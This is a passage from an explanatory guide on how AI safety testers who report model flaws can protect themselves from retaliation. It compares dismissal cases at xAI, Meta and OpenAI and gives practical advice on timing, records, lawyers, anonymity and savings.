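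A breach of confidentiality is an especially convenient ground for dismissal, because almost anyone who documents a flaw has handled sensitive material. Testers save outputs, read logs and discuss weaknesses with colleagues. A company that searches a year of someone's messages has a good chance of finding one that broke a rule. The breach may also be real and serious. To judge whether it was the actual reason for the dismissal, a court can ask whether the company began searching before or after the employee's report, and whether it dismissed other people for the same conduct.

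Employees usually rely on timing, since the dates are the one part of the story they can establish without the company's files.

| Person | Specific flaw? | Regulator or Congress? | Time before dismissal | Company's stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, xAI | Yes, dangerous and biased answers | No | Less than 11 weeks after his July warnings; the week of his planned presentation | None public |
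| Baig, WhatsApp | Yes, account takeovers and scraping | SEC and Labor Department | Under two months after telling Zuckerberg about the SEC | Poor performance |
| DeFriez, Meta | A research practice | Congress | Eight months after the disclosure; four after the press coverage | Reorganisation |
| Sevedge, Meta | A research practice | Congress | A year after the disclosure; eight months after the press coverage | Reorganisation |
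| Beiermeister, OpenAI | No, a planned product | None known | Within weeks of her objections | Sex discrimination |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI | No | None known | About a month after METR published its Hugging Face report | Mishandling information |

A short gap between a report and a firing can suggest retaliation, but an employee who expects to lose their job may also hurry to file a report, and a company can point to a poor review from before the report. The timing in Baig's case was among the most suspicious in the table, but it did not save his case because a court considers why the employer acted only after it accepts that the report was protected.

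The employer must also have known who made the report, so anonymity can weaken a later lawsuit. DeFriez and Sevedge's lawyers spend much of their letter explaining how Meta could have identified their clients. They say that in November 2025 Meta asked a former colleague, Jason Sattizahn, who the anonymous researchers were, and that a court upheld his objection to answering. Meta tried again when cross-examining him in February 2026. The lawyers present this as a hunt for their clients, but Meta had already given DeFriez notice in January, so it could argue that it was still asking because it did not yet know he was one of the researchers. The researchers could reply that Meta only wanted confirmation.

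DeFriez's account would date the monitoring to about February 2025, seven months before the September article and three months before he and his colleagues went to Congress. If the dates are right, Meta's hostility may have begun with his internal complaints. That could support a claim based on those complaints and weaken one based on the disclosure to Congress.

### The employers' case for trust

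OpenAI defended the October dismissals by saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). This is a good argument, because safety staff see unreleased models, working attacks and gaps in the company's defences, and a careless message about any of them could help a criminal or a rival. If a company could never dismiss safety staff for mishandling such material, it would probably let fewer people see it, and testing would suffer. Outside evaluators depend on the same trust, because a company will not give them employee-like access if it expects its secrets to leak. Employers also have reasons to say little publicly about a dismissal, including the privacy of the dismissed employee and of any colleague who complained.

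This argument supports clear rules and consistent punishment, but it does not explain why a company would give a dismissed employee no written reason, as Korbak says happened to him. OpenAI could protect its secrets and still tell each person which message or file broke which policy. It could also show the evidence to someone independent of the managers involved, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, whose members already receive confidential safety information. Without such a check, staff have only the company's written promise not to retaliate and cannot see whether it keeps that promise.

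Testers also have to trust the company. A tester who believes that contact with an approved evaluator could end their career will tell the evaluator less, so the company will learn less about its own models.

### What lowers the risk

A tester can report most flaws, such as Flaw A, the image generator that sexualises a nurse, in an ordinary ticket without a lawyer. But they should see an independent lawyer before the first report that accuses someone of breaking the law, contradicts a public statement by the company or threatens a major launch. If the company later dismisses them, it will be too late to change what the report said or who received it, and Baig's case suggests how much both can matter. A tester may need separate advice on disclosure and dismissal. The non-profit Whistleblower Aid is handling DeFriez and Sevedge's disclosures, while an employment firm is handling their dismissals.

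The tester's dated log of reports should also record what changed after each one, such as a cancelled meeting, a new manager or sudden criticism of work that had earned praise. It should include the dates of past performance reviews, because companies often give "poor performance" as their explanation. None of this requires copying confidential files. If the company dismisses the tester, the tester should ask for the reason in writing, and note the exact words if the company gives it only in a meeting, because an explanation that later changes is useful evidence.

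Employees should also keep records of their permissions. Someone who works with outside evaluators, as Korbak did, should ask a manager to confirm by email what they may share and with whom. Someone who no longer needs access to an account should keep a copy of the request to remove that access and follow up until the IT department confirms the removal. Such records would have made the disputes over Korbak's messages and Wang's email much easier to settle.

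At least one report should go to a recipient whom the law recognises. A research lead on another team may be the best person to fix a model but have no authority over the tester and no responsibility for investigating complaints. The tester can send the technical details to the research lead, and a short formal report naming the suspected violation to their own manager or to Compliance. If the tester then takes the concern to a regulator, their lawyer should first check that the regulator's law covers the flaw.

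Anonymity protects a tester most when many people could have written the report. So few people would know about the missing monitor in Flaw C that the company could guess the author within a day and later deny having guessed. The tester may be safer signing that report, because the signature proves that the company knew who wrote it. Beri and Baker note that openness can also deter retaliation by making it more obvious. For Flaw B, where dozens of people may have seen the messages about the failing safeguard, an anonymous report through a lawyer makes more sense.

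Finally, the tester needs money to live on. Kim sued nearly nine months after losing his job. The judge dismissed Baig's complaint 13 months after he lost his job, before any trial. A tester planning a serious report should therefore have enough savings or promised support to last at least a year, and should find out which shares the company could cancel. Before relying on a support fund, the tester should ask whether it covers rent and health insurance as well as legal fees, how long the payments last, and whether it expects the tester to speak to the press in return.

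The strain can be as hard to bear as the loss of income. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 people who reported pharmaceutical companies, in which half described health problems from stress, including panic attacks and insomnia. They suspect this distress often affects whistleblowers' decisions. This is another reason to have a lawyer read the report before the tester sends it, and to agree on next steps while the tester still has a job and time to think.
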